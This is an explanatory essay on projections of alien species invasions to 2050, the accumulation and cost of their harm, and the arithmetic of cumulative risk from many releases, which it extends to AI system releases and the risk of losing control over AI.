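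The team projects that Europe will gain 2,543 species, plus or minus 237. That margin is the spread among the 100 runs, which all use the same method and assume that the same trends continue, so it leaves out most of the ways the projection could be wrong. The projection for fishes on Pacific islands is zero, plus or minus zero, though it would be surprising if no new fish species reached any of the islands in 45 years.

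### What the 36 per cent measures

The overall figure of 36 per cent is the average of the increases for eight continents. The team calculated each continent's increase by averaging the percentage increases for its species groups, giving each group the same weight. Europe's 64 per cent is the average of seven such figures, from 13 per cent for mammals to 100 per cent for crustaceans. Eight additional mammal species count for about half as much as 997 additional plant species because the mammals started from a very small number.

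The projections for each continent cover only vascular plants, fishes, birds and arthropods. The team left out the other three groups to make continents comparable. The last column below gives a rough figure for the increase in the combined number of species in the four included groups, using starting numbers recovered by dividing the projected gains by the published percentages.

| Continent | Published average across groups | New species by 2050, four groups | Increase in the combined number, four groups |
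|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 64% | 2,543 | about 40% |
| Temperate Asia | 50% | 1,597 | about 50% |
| Southern America | 49% | 1,391 | about 34% |
| Africa | 39% | 767 | about 19% |
| Tropical Asia | 30% | 360 | about 13% |
| Northern America | 23% | 1,484 | about 15% |
| Pacific Islands | 21% | 132 | about 3% |
| Australasia | 16% | 1,286 | about 24% |

The average of the last column is about 25 per cent. Plants make up most of the species and their projected growth is moderate, while smaller groups have the highest percentages. Australasia is the only place where the combined number is projected to grow faster than the published average, because its number of plant species grows faster than its other groups. Both averages are valid, but the combined number is better for estimating how many more species a continent will have.

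The 2025 assessment by Seebens and colleagues describes the 36 per cent as an average increase across eight continental regions. The more common mistake is to read it as growth in a single worldwide total. Seebens encouraged this reading in a press statement from Stellenbosch University, saying that "worldwide, by 2050 we will see an increase of 36 percent". IPBES's factsheet *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts* also puts the total number of alien species worldwide about 36 per cent higher in 2050 than in 2005.

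A species that is already alien in North America and then settles in Europe adds one to Europe's total and nothing to the world's, so a continental growth rate may not apply worldwide. Stellenbosch University puts the worldwide number in 2005 at more than 35,000. A rise of 36 per cent by 2050 would add about 12,600 species, or 280 a year. At the IPBES rate of roughly 200 new alien species a year, the total would grow by about 26 per cent. That rate could rise, but the 2020 model does not project the worldwide total.

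### How much of the rise is built in

Two extrapolations keep the numbers growing in the model. One is the rate of first records, where the rules of the fourth step favour steady growth. If a rising curve and a hump-shaped one fit about equally well, the model uses the rising one. The team wanted to avoid projecting false declines from noisy data, which is a good reason to be wary of the hump-shaped curve, but these rules also tend to make the model miss the early signs of a real decline.

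The projection also depends on the pool of species that could be introduced. Suppose that a pool holds 2,000 species, all equally likely to be introduced, and that 2,000 introductions have already brought in about 1,264 of them. Another 1,000 introductions from the same pool would add about 290 species, an increase of 23 per cent. If 1,000 species not yet introduced join the pool first, the same introductions would add about 492, an increase of 39 per cent. The model assumes that nearly all of the pools keep growing until 2050 at the rate of their last segment. The test on 1950 to 2005 favours pools that change, so it is reasonable to infer that they grew up to 2005. Growth could easily slow after that, if only because trade has fewer unconnected regions left to open up.

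Seebens and colleagues call their projection a business-as-usual scenario. It includes no laws, treaties, trade forecasts or climate models. They name several things that could break the trend, including stricter biosecurity, land-use change, faster climate change and a change in transport as large as the introduction of the shipping container in the 1950s. They left these drivers out because data on many of them go back only 50 to 100 years and don't cover every group. They add that numbers of emerging alien species grew at a surprisingly stable pace in the twentieth century despite political upheavals, but concede that this may be because they grouped the data so coarsely, by continent and five-year interval. The two waves that Bonnamour and colleagues found in insect and plant invasions are a reason to doubt that stability.

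The team defends its method by comparing it with scenarios of climate change and biodiversity loss, which also use business as usual as a baseline. The comparison is only partly fair, because climate scenarios give explicit figures for population and economic growth, so a reader can see what "usual" means and change it. In the alien species projections, business as usual means the curve that fitted the records up to 2005.

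Hulme et al. (2026) make the same criticism of forecasts that extrapolate from current data, saying they rarely consider how the drivers of invasion change over time. Such forecasts could be too high or too low. IPBES expects numbers to rise faster than projected because the main drivers are set to intensify. *Capacity of countries to reduce biological invasions* cites forecasts that global freight demand will grow three- to sevenfold between 2015 and 2050, and warns that without effective biosecurity the number of alien species could greatly exceed the projection.

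Better controls would reduce the number of new alien species, but a single success doesn't change a continental total very much. If the Great Lakes had kept gaining 26 species every 13 years instead of 4, they would have gained about 76 more over 45 years. The projection for Northern America is roughly 1,500 species in four groups. The comparison is loose because the two figures cover different organisms, but it helps to explain why Seebens and colleagues think that only coordinated action across borders could slow the rise on a large scale. In the press statement, Seebens says that Europe has great potential for such measures because its rules are comparatively lax.

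### Forecasts that start from ships

A projection can also begin with the traffic. Sardain, Sardain and Leung (2019), in *Global forecasts of shipping traffic and biological invasions to 2050*, used records of more than 50 million voyages from 2006 to 2014 and divided the world's coasts into 15 regions. They adapted the gravity model from economics, in which trade between two places increases with the size of their economies and decreases with the distance between them:

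log(voyages) = *a* + *b* log(GDP of origin) + *c* log(GDP of destination) − *d* log(distance) + other terms

The other terms cover population, shared borders and languages, colonial history and trade agreements. The team then adjusted each route for how much busier or quieter it had been than the formula predicted. Its projections used population and economic growth from five scenarios that climate researchers use, ranging from a shift toward sustainability to rapid growth powered by fossil fuels.

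In these forecasts, there are 3.4 to 13 times as many voyages between regions in 2050 as in 2014. The expected number of marine invasions per region rises from 1.18 a year to between 3.9 and 23.4 over the same period. Almost all of this increase comes from growth in shipping, and Northeast Asia becomes the main source of invasions for most regions. Climate change alone would lower the expected number slightly, to 1.14 a year, because it makes the waters at the two ends of a typical voyage a little less alike.

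The traffic model did well in a separate test. Fitted to data from 2006 to 2009, it predicted 90 per cent of the variation in traffic between regions in 2014, and a 1.81-fold increase in traffic compared with an actual increase of 2.03-fold. That is a short test for a forecast reaching 36 years ahead. Traffic in the data grew by 258 per cent between 2006 and 2014, or about 17 per cent a year, whereas Sardain and colleagues estimated fourfold growth between 1992 and 2012, or about 7 per cent a year. Better tracking of ships may account for some of the recent surge, just as greater search effort can increase the number of species recorded.

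The step from ships to invasions is weaker. Sardain and colleagues add up the probabilities of invasion without keeping track of which species each port has already sent, because nobody has lists of the species in every port. Their model therefore never runs out of new species, and the thousandth ship on a route adds as much risk as the first. The 2020 model includes a limited pool of species but leaves out trade. First records of algae, insects and molluscs levelled off as imports grew, which suggests that depletion, or something like it, matters. For a country already at three quarters of its maximum rate, the curve that fitted those groups implies that thirteen times the imports would bring only 30 per cent more first records a year. Crustaceans, which often travel in ballast water, showed no levelling off, so the twentyfold figure isn't absurd for them, but it is best seen as an upper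 limit.

The forecast also doesn't account for cleaner ships. If the ballast water treaty and similar rules made every voyage 85 per cent less likely to bring in a new species, about as much as discoveries fell in the Great Lakes, the low forecast would drop to half the 2014 level and the high one to three times that level. The benefit would be smaller in practice because ballast rules don't cover animals attached to hulls. Sardain and colleagues say that their forecasts are mainly for comparing regions and scenarios, not for giving a precise number of future invasions.

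### Stories about the future

Another group of 30 researchers, 24 of them invasion biologists, used written scenarios instead of calculations. They met online and at a workshop in Vienna in October 2016, and chose pairs of forces that they considered important and hard to predict, such as global trade and social norms. For each of four pairs, they wrote four scenarios for the world in 2050. They then rated whether the number of established invasive species in each scenario would grow faster or more slowly than it does now.

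The 16 stories fell into four clusters, two with high levels of invasion and two with lower ones. In one of the high clusters, invasions increase even though trade declines, because governments stop cooperating, environmental policies weaken and people go on degrading land. Invasion levels are lowest in the stories where regions pursue sustainable development and people consume less. *European scenarios for future biological invasions* (2024) adapts this work into four futures for Europe up to 2050.

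These results are opinions, and the method makes them somewhat circular, because each working group rated only the stories it had written. They also conflict with the shipping forecast. Among the standard climate scenarios, Sardain and colleagues project the biggest increases in invasions in the sustainable world and the fossil-fuelled one, because both have fast economic growth and less inequality between countries. The biologists grouped the sustainable world with their lower-invasion stories. Most of the conflict probably comes from biosecurity, which the standard scenarios don't specify. Sardain and colleagues hold it constant, while the biologists assume that a society that cares about sustainability would also inspect its cargo.

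### Where plants could live

The newest large forecast, *The global geography of plant invasion risk* (Omer, Dullinger and colleagues, 2026), covers land that would suit alien plants, whether or not they ever reach it. It includes 9,701 established alien plants, about 70 per cent of the known total. For each plant, the researchers identified the combinations of climate, soil and land use in which it grows, then mapped every 10-by-10-kilometre square of land with similar conditions, both now and in 2071 to 2100.

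Hotspots, which the team defines as land suitable for at least a tenth of these plants, now cover 33.9 per cent of the world's land. The share rises to 37.7 per cent under mild climate and land-use change and 36.6 per cent under severe change. The severe figure is lower because hot, dry regions lose more hotspots, even as cold regions gain them. The number of species a typical square is suitable for rises by about a quarter, from 537 to 662 or 669 depending on the scenario. Under severe change, nearly a fifth of today's hotspots stop being hotspots.

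Omer and colleagues mapped every suitable square as if the plants could reach it. When they counted only the continents where each plant is already established, the overall risk was lower, especially in the Americas. They also assumed that no further species would join the list, although they expect more to do so. To test how much this matters, they redid the map using only species first recorded by 1850, then by 1900 and by 1950, and the pattern stayed the same each time. The plants that arrived later seem to grow well in much the same places as the earlier ones. So a country could stop every new plant at the border and still see the ones it already has spread into more of its land.

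Some forecasts for particular groups predict an end to the rise. The 2025 assessment by Seebens and colleagues cites work suggesting that, on current trends, the main crop-producing countries will be saturated with crop pests and diseases by 2050. That is plausible because these organisms depend on a fairly short list of crops and so have a limited pool of species, but it would be risky to extend the forecast to garden plants or insects in general. The assessment also lists the lack of models that can robustly project invasions among the main limits on all such forecasts.

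### Checking the projection against records since 2005

Twenty-one of the projection's 45 years have now passed, and national lists offer a rough comparison. The Czech list of alien plants grew by 14 per cent between 2002 and 2022, while the projected rise of 24 per cent over 45 years for European plants works out at about 10 per cent over 20 years. The similarity is encouraging, but it isn't a test of the projection, because the Czech Republic gains plants from its neighbours that are not new to Europe, and a revised list can also include species that earlier botanists missed.

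Comparing a continent's 2005 total with a total from a later database would be worse, because for mammals, birds and vascular plants the specialist databases and the full one behind the 2025 assessment differ by nearly 30 per cent. That is almost as much as the growth projected from 2005 to 2050.

The evidence so far mostly agrees with the model's projection of slower growth for fishes. Haubrock and colleagues found that new fish records had been declining for decades, although they used a later version of the same database.

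The model projects 299 more alien bird species in Europe by 2050, an increase of 88 per cent, from records that end in 2005. After an outbreak of bird flu that year, the European Union banned imports of caged birds, and according to the 2025 assessment the ban has greatly restricted the bird trade with other continents. Many of the birds introduced in the late twentieth century came through the pet trade, so the projection extends a trend whose main source has largely disappeared. Europeans still trade captive-bred birds among themselves, and some will escape, but an 88 per cent increase now looks unlikely.

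A proper check would count, for each continent, the species first recorded there in 2006 or later, using the projection's database and rules. The projection for Europe averages about 57 such species a year in the four main groups, with somewhat fewer in the early years if the rate is rising. The public file of the 2026 release of the First Records Database has the necessary species, places and years. The first ten years should be reasonably complete by now, at least for plants and birds. Because late reports can only add to the count, a count well above the projection would already be informative, while one well below it would be harder to interpret until more late reports had come in.

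## How harm accumulates as species keep arriving

Even if the projections for 2050 were exactly right, they would give only the number of species, not the damage those species do. The First Records Database does not record whether a species went on to ruin a crop or wipe out a native bird. Estimating harm from arrivals also requires the share of arrivals that do damage, the damage each of these does in a year, and the number of years the damage lasts.

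Researchers have much more data on the share of established alien species that cause harm than on how large the damage is or how long it lasts, but even estimates of the share disagree. The 2023 IPBES summary found evidence of harm for 6 per cent of established alien plants, whereas *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* gives about 2,500 invasive plants out of some 14,000 established ones, or 18 per cent. Compilers probably differ in how much evidence they require before calling a plant invasive.

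### A steady flow of arrivals

Suppose that 10 harmful species arrive in a country every year, and that each does one unit of harm a year from then on. After 50 years, 500 species are doing 500 units of harm a year, even though the rate of arrivals never rose. Yearly harm grew in a straight line from zero and averaged 250 units, so total harm over the 50 years is about 12,500 units.

With *a* harmful arrivals a year, each doing damage *d* a year, the general formulas after *t* years are

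yearly harm = *adt*

cumulative harm = *adt*²/2

Extending the period from 50 to 100 years doubles yearly harm to 1,000 units and quadruples cumulative harm to 50,000. Each later row of the table changes one assumption from the first row.

| Assumption | Yearly harm in year 50 | Cumulative harm over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful arrivals a year, permanent damage | 500 | 12,500 |
| Arrivals grow by 2 per cent a year | about 850 | about 17,900 |
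| Arrivals stop after year 25 | 250 | about 9,400 |
| Eradication after 20 years on average | about 180 | about 6,300 |
| Each species' damage halves every 10 years | about 140 | about 5,200 |
| Damage starts 20 years after arrival | 300 | 4,500 |

When species keep arriving, yearly harm levels off only if the damage from each one ends or fades. The ceiling is the number of arrivals per year times the average duration of the damage. With 10 arrivals a year, each doing one unit of harm a year until it is eradicated after 20 years, yearly harm levels off at 10 × 20 = 200 units. Halving the arrivals lowers the ceiling as much as halving the duration. If arrivals keep growing by 2 per cent a year, so does the ceiling.

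*Scientists' warning* reports that rats and cats have been eradicated from increasingly large islands, and that weeds have been biologically controlled across whole continents. But the Great Lakes look more like the third row, with hardly any new arrivals and the old ones still doing damage. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* acknowledges that biologists have documented shrinking effects in some cases, but describes a long delay before any noticeable effect as the norm. Eradicating an invader also does not bring back the species that died out, and invasive species have played a key role in 60 per cent of plant and animal extinctions worldwide, according to IPBES's *The thematic assessment report on invasive alien species and their control*.

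### Invasion debt

In the last row of the table, 200 harmful species have arrived by year 50 without yet doing any damage. Even if the country then kept out every new species, yearly harm would climb from 300 units to 500 over the next 20 years. Ecologists call this kind of delayed consequence an invasion debt.

Essl, Dullinger and colleagues (2011), in *Socioeconomic legacy yields an invasion debt*, compared the numbers of established alien species from ten groups of organisms in 28 European countries with indicators of economic activity from 1900 and 2000. The 1900 indicators matched the species numbers better, although most of the introductions happened after 1950. Birds and insects, which disperse easily, matched recent activity more closely than other groups did. The team concluded that the full effect of today's economic activity on biological invasions will probably not appear for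 several decades.

The evidence is indirect. Countries that were rich in 1900 may also have the longest traditions of natural history, and therefore the most complete species lists. *Capacity of countries to reduce biological invasions* similarly reports that past trade and governance explained recent numbers of established species better than recent trade and governance did, but its data go back only to 1996. Both studies count species, so they are more direct evidence of a delay in establishment or detection than of a delay in damage.

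Rouget, Robertson and colleagues (2016), in *Invasion debt*, split the debt into four parts:

| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Introduction debt | Species still to be introduced |
| Establishment debt | Introduced species that will become invasive |
| Spread debt | Additional area that invaders will occupy |
| Impact debt | Additional damage that will result |

Border controls can still prevent introduction debt, but not the other three parts, which come from species already in the country. If species *j* has a chance *pⱼ* of being introduced in any year, the expected number of new introductions over *T* years is the sum of 1 − (1 − *pⱼ*)^*T* over all the species not yet present.

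Rouget and colleagues estimated those three parts for Australian acacias in South Africa, where people have introduced 66 species and 14 are invasive. A species counted towards the establishment debt only if enough of the country had a suitable climate. They then multiplied three scores for each species, each either 1 or 0.5, for how widely people plant it, whether it is invasive elsewhere, and whether it arrived before 1877. An acacia that scored 1, 1 and 0.5 counted as half a future invasive species. Adding the results for all the species gave about four more invasive species.

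To estimate spread, the team assumed that every species extends its area by 10 per cent a year within land of suitable climate, which adds 62,260 square kilometres in 20 years. Clearing acacias costs about $9,535 per square kilometre, so clearing the added area would cost $594 million. A government programme spent $83 million on clearing acacias between 1998 and 2008.

The cost estimate is rough. The scores of 1 and 0.5 are judgements, and the same growth rate is applied to species that have been spreading for a century and to species that have not started. The total uses clearing costs as a proxy for damage, so it leaves out lost water and grazing land. The estimate is more useful for deciding which species to tackle first than for predicting the total cost. *Acacia paradoxa* grows in only one place in South Africa but could occupy a large part of the country, so eradicating it now would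 be cheap compared with waiting. *Acacia saligna* has less room left to spread, but it is already too widespread to eradicate.

The European team drew a similar lesson in a press release from UFZ (2010), a German environmental research centre. They called for early warning and rapid response for species already present that are likely to become the greatest threats, and for control of the species doing the most harm.

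A newer model, in *Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species*, combines a population's growth with the cost it causes at each density. In the model, costs stay minimal for a long time and then rise abruptly, even for some species whose numbers seem to have stabilised. Part of this abruptness comes from the model's assumption of a density threshold for damage. If real species behave this way, a country that judges alien species by their present costs will tend to act too late.

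### Estimates of the cost

Most worldwide cost estimates now draw on *InvaCost, a public database of the economic costs of biological invasions worldwide*, which began with 2,419 estimates from journal articles and official or unpublished reports. In *High and rising economic costs of biological invasions worldwide*, Diagne, Leroy and colleagues (2021) kept 1,319 of them, excluding costs that were only potential, came from sources they judged unreliable, or had no known starting year.

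The remaining cost estimates add up to $1.288 trillion for 1970 to 2017, in 2017 dollars, or $26.8 billion a year. Damage was about 13 times spending on managing invasions. The yearly average rose to $83.3 billion in 2000–2009, then dropped to $29.2 billion in 2010–2017. Diagne and colleagues attribute the drop to late reporting, which also lowers counts of first records in the most recent years.

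To correct for it, the team left out the least complete years and fitted several kinds of trend line to the logarithm of yearly costs. The fitted cost rises from between $1.0 billion and $3.1 billion in 1990 to between $46.8 billion and $162.7 billion in 2017, roughly tripling every decade. The team expected costs to rise or stabilise, and treated any recent decline as a probable sign of missing data. That is reasonable when reports arrive late, but the expectation came from the growing number of invasive species, so the cost trend is not fully independent evidence that more species bring more damage.

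The choice of estimates matters even more than the choice of curve. With looser filters, the 2017 cost would have been $5.4 trillion, 33 times as high. That is about a fifteenth of the world's economic output that year, which is hard to believe.

IPBES's *The role of businesses in the management and governance of biological invasions* puts the cost of invasions in 2019 at more than $423 billion, and reports that documented costs have quadrupled every decade since 1970. IPBES rates both claims "established but incomplete", its label for findings with general agreement but few supporting studies. Two more years of growth at the rate found by Diagne and colleagues would have raised their highest 2017 figure only to about $200 billion. The rest of the gap must come from differences in data or method.

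### How much of the increase is better reporting

Diagne and colleagues say that nobody can currently separate rising costs from rising reporting. Costs that triple every decade grow about 175-fold in 47 years. The running total of first records grew by only about 60 per cent between 1970 and 2014, and the world economy roughly quadrupled. By a rough calculation, these two increases would together raise costs about sixfold, which leaves a factor of more than 25 unexplained.

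Species that were already present also spread, which could account for a lot of the increase in damage. If damage is proportional to area, an invader that extends its area by 10 per cent a year, like the South African acacias, does about 2.6 times as much damage after a decade. But an invader that kept this up from 1970 to 2017 would occupy nearly 90 times its original area, and few species have that much suitable land.

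Reporting increased. *The impacts of biological invasions* (Haubrock, Everts and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of scientific publications on the impacts of alien species grew exponentially from the 1980s until 2010. More studies produce more cost estimates, even for damage that had been going on for years. Reported damage grew about sixfold per decade, while spending on management less than doubled. Spending appears in government budgets, so its trend may be less distorted by changes in research. But spending may also have lagged because governments failed to keep up with the damage.

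Better reporting probably explains a large part of the increase, though any precise share would be a guess. Incomplete reporting also makes the recorded costs too low. *Underexplored and growing economic costs of invasive alien trees* found no cost records for more than 80 per cent of known invasive trees, and 79 per cent of the data used by Diagne and colleagues come from rich regions. More than half of the entries also lacked the years in which the cost occurred. When a cost recurred for an unknown time, the team counted only one year. In the stock-and-flow example, counting one year of damage per species would give 500 units over 50 years instead of 12,500.

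Cost totals also leave out benefits. Haubrock and colleagues describe two alien rabbitfishes in the Mediterranean that have turned algal forests into bare rock but rank first in Cyprus's catch by volume and value. A fisherman and a marine biologist could reasonably disagree about whether these fish are a net loss.

### Does harm rise in proportion to numbers?

Harmful species differ greatly in the damage they do, although the stock-and-flow example treats them as equal. Of the $591 billion in costs that Diagne and colleagues could each assign to a single group of organisms, insects account for about 63 per cent, mammals for about 25 per cent and plants for less than 2 per cent. Yet in the 2025 assessment by Seebens and colleagues, established alien plants outnumber alien mammals by at least 35 to 1. Some of this imbalance reflects what economists have chosen to study, and Diagne and colleagues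 warn against reading much into it.

Expected harm can rise in proportion to the number of arrivals even when some species do far more damage than others. Suppose that one newcomer in 100 causes 51 units of harm a year and each of the others causes half a unit. The average is about one unit per species, but actual harm is much less regular. A decade with 100 arrivals has a 37 per cent chance of including none of the most harmful species, in which case it adds 50 units to yearly harm instead of the expected 100.

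Harm may not rise in proportion to the number of alien species if later arrivals differ from earlier ones. Since about 1950, there have been fewer new mammals and more new insects. Emerging alien species could do more or less harm than average, since we have no earlier invasions by them to learn from. Many of the most troublesome alien species arrived several decades ago, but that doesn't show that newcomers are milder, because they have had less time to spread.

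Alien species can also help one another to establish, spread or do damage, which ecologists call invasional meltdown. In an experiment that Haubrock and colleagues cite, a North American weed, *Conyza canadensis*, helped other alien plants to outgrow native ones in nutrient-rich soil. If harm depends on such pairings, it can grow much faster than the number of species, because 100 species form 4,950 pairs and 200 form 19,900.

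Other interactions reduce the damage. A second pest can't destroy a harvest that the first has already destroyed, and a predator that arrives after its prey has died out does less harm than it would have done earlier. People also deliberately import alien insects to attack alien pests. Nobody has measured how these effects balance out worldwide, so the idea that harm grows in proportion to the number of alien species is a convenient middle assumption.

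### What experts expect

Essl, Lenzner and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers of future alien species impacts*, asked invasion biologists how large an increase over current conditions would cause a "major negative impact" on biodiversity by 2050. Of the 50 invited, 36 answered. The median answer was 20 to 30 per cent in most of the 14 settings, which included climate zones, groups of organisms and levels of economic development. It was 20 per cent for vertebrates and microorganisms and 30 per cent for plants. Even in a best-case scenario, respondents expected trade and transport, climate change and economic development to contribute significantly to major impacts.

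These are opinions from a narrow group. The respondents were essentially the paper's authors, all but one of whom completed the survey. Essl and colleagues note that the group leaned towards senior men from Europe and North America. Respondents rated their certainty in their own answers from 1 (extremely uncertain) to 5 (extremely certain), and the averages ranged from 2.3 for microorganisms to 3.4 for vertebrates.

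The threshold for a major impact was also low, since the definition included the local extinction of a single native species. Alien species have already caused such extinctions in many places, so it is unclear what another 20 or 30 per cent would add.

A more basic ambiguity is what would have to increase to reach the experts' threshold. The survey asked about growth in the *impacts* of invasive species, while the caption of the paper's main graph describes growth in alien species. Neither study tested whether impacts grow in proportion to species numbers. Unless they do, the projected 36 per cent average rise in species numbers by 2050 can't be compared with the threshold to predict major impacts.

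## The risk from one release and from many

Some harm comes as a single event, such as a predator reaching an island and wiping out the last population of a flightless bird, rather than adding up gradually, species by species. The risk is then the chance that the event ever happens, and an event that is very unlikely after one release can be almost certain after thousands.

### Adding up small chances

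Call the event a disaster, and let *p* be the per-release risk, the chance that a single release of a species or an AI system leads to one. Each release then passes safely with probability 1 − *p*. If the releases are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells us nothing about the outcome of another, these probabilities multiply, and all *N* releases pass safely with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

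1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

*Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk*, a chapter of a National Academies report on ballast water, uses the same formula. *N* is the number of organisms that a ship discharges, and *p* is the chance that a given organism founds a population. Even if *p* is low, the chance of an invasion "increases inexorably to one" as more organisms arrive.

For a per-release risk of one in a thousand, the formula gives these results:

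| Releases | Expected number of disasters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | more than 99.99% |

When the expected number of disasters is small, it almost equals the chance of at least one. The two figures differ more as the expected number approaches one, because some runs of 1,000 releases then cause two or three disasters. At an expected number of one, 37 per cent of runs cause none. The number of releases also connects Freitas-Groff's two kinds of estimate for AI, the risk per event and the risk over a period.

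A single released AI system can go through a huge number of trials, because it answers millions of requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures as the number of requests times the chance of failure per request. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in ten million requests, a test of 10,000 requests would have about a one in a thousand chance of revealing this, yet a billion requests would produce about a hundred dangerous answers. The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. The paper's narrowest definition counts only harmful answers, a broader one adds any failure to refuse, and the broadest also adds gibberish.

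### When releases grow and risk falls

Neither the pace of releases nor their risk has to stay the same. If release number *i* has risk *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p_N*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*S*)

where *S* is the sum of all the individual risks. The approximation is good as long as each risk is small. So what matters is the sum, however the risk is spread among the releases.

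Suppose there are 100 releases in the first year, the number doubles every year, and each release has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance of a disaster in the first year is 1 per cent. After five years there have been 3,100 releases, and the chance that at least one has caused a disaster is 27 per cent. After ten years there have been 102,300 releases, and about ten disasters are expected, half of them in the final year.

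If the per-release risk also halves every year, each year adds the same 0.01 expected disasters. Over ten years that makes 0.1 expected disasters and a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one. A release in the tenth year would then have to be 512 times safer than one in the first.

| Per-release risk, starting at 1 in 10,000 | Expected disasters in ten years | Chance of at least one in ten years | Chance if the trend never ends |
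|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 10.2 | more than 99.99% | 100% |
| Falls by a quarter every year | 1.1 | 68% | 100% |
| Halves every year | 0.1 | 9.5% | 100% |
| Falls by two thirds every year | 0.03 | 2.9% | 3.0% |

If the risk per release halves each time the number of releases doubles, the yearly chance of disaster stays at about 1 per cent, and the chance of at least one disaster over a century reaches 63 per cent. The yearly chance falls only if the risk per release falls faster than the number of releases grows.

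The economist Gan (2026) applies the same arithmetic to an irreversible loss of human control over AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed a cap on this risk, with 1 per cent a month for each company as its example. If five companies ran at that cap for a year and their risks were independent, their hazards would total 0.6 and the chance of catastrophe would be about 45 per cent. A cap per company therefore limits total risk only if the number of companies is also limited.

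Gan also separates two sources of danger, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model, and state hazard comes from each month that a model of a given strength is in use. Spreading the same advances over more months adds state hazard without changing the step hazard. During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues. A sum over releases includes only step hazard, so it understates the danger from a system that could cause a disaster at any time while people use it.

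Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a related point about technology in general. If the future holds a fixed sequence of experiments, each with its own risk, doing them sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, while abandoning the later ones lowers it. But if the danger depends on how long civilisation stays at a risky stage of technology, moving through that stage faster can lower the total. In the 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero. Applying these results to AI requires first deciding how much of the danger comes from new releases and how much from systems already in use.

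### Risks that never add up to certainty

If independent releases go on indefinitely, the chance of disaster stays below 1 only if the per-release risks have a finite sum. For any risk *p*, 1 − *p* is at most e^(−*p*), so the chance that every release passes safely is at most e^(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of the risks. This bound shrinks to zero as *S* grows without limit. Conversely, 1 − *p* is at least e^(−2*p*) whenever *p* is at most a half, so a finite sum leaves some chance of never having a disaster, as long as no single release is certain to cause one.

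A falling risk isn't enough. Suppose that the second release has a risk of 1/2, the third 1/3, and the *n*th 1/*n*. The chance of a clean run is then

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (*N* − 1)/*N* = 1/*N*

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. After 1,000 releases, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is one in a thousand, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If the risk of the *n*th release is 1/*n*² instead, the chance of a clean run is (*N* + 1)/(2*N*). This levels off at one half, so a disaster may never happen.

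The philosopher Toby Ord used this kind of reasoning in his 2020 book on existential risk, the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential, in passages collected in the blog post *What is existential security*. At a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5 per cent of the time it has already existed. If the risk instead fell by a tenth every century, from 1 per cent to 0.9 to 0.81, the risks would add up to 10 per cent, and humanity would have a 90.46 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. Ord describes the total as a risk budget that all generations have to share.

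*Survival Strategies* (2008) gives a convenient way to express such a sum. If each year's risk is a constant fraction *b* of the previous year's, all future years together are about as dangerous as 1/(1 − *b*) years at today's risk. With *b* = 0.6, that is 2.5 years. Ord's example uses centuries instead of years, with *b* = 0.9, so the whole future is about as dangerous as ten centuries at 1 per cent risk each.

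In practice, how large the sum gets within the period people care about matters more than whether it is finite. If the *n*th release has a risk of 0.001/*n*, the sum is infinite, but a billion releases bring only a 2.1 per cent chance of disaster, whereas the 1/*n*² series has a finite sum and ends in disaster half the time. *What is existential security* similarly notes that a constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

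Ord gives two reasons why risk might keep falling without ever-increasing effort: some measures, such as better institutions, lower the risk in every later period, and the number of dangerous new technologies may be limited. A limited number of technologies is like a fixed pool of candidate species. If a region's pool holds 1,000 species and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being disastrous there, the chance of disaster can't exceed about 63 per cent, however many shipments arrive, provided that repeat arrivals of the same species add no new risk. But the records suggest that real pools have grown, which would raise that limit.

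Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) objects to reasoning from cumulative risk. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million, so a change in cumulative risk that looks tiny can require an enormous change in the risk per century. People today also have little control over what happens a thousand centuries from now. The objection works well against claims about how much a present-day project is worth when the distant future is at stake. It is weaker for ten years of releases under one set of regulators, who can influence most of the risks in the sum.

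### When a thousand releases are one trial

Everything so far assumes that the risks are independent. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* argues that if humanity grows into more and more independent groups, its risk can fall fast enough to give it a chance of surviving indefinitely, but the argument may fail if disasters in different places are correlated.

Suppose that there is a 1 per cent chance that every release has a risk of 0.1, perhaps because of a flaw that all the releases share, and a 99 per cent chance that none has any risk. The average per-release risk is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, the same as in the first table. The chance of at least one disaster is now

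0.01 × (1 − 0.9^*N*)

| Releases | Independent, risk 0.001 each | Shared cause, average risk 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

If a thousand releases share one possible flaw, the chance of a disaster can't exceed 1 per cent, which is the chance that the flaw exists. If it does exist, the first 44 releases have a 99 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so the remaining 956 add very little to the risk.

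The chance of at least one disaster depends on how many separate uncertainties the releases contain. If the 1,000 releases come from 20 families of 50, and each family has its own 1 per cent chance of a flaw, that chance is 18 per cent. A partly shared cause lowers the risk less than one might expect. If half of the average risk comes from a shared flaw and the other half is independent, the chance over 1,000 releases is still about 40 per cent.

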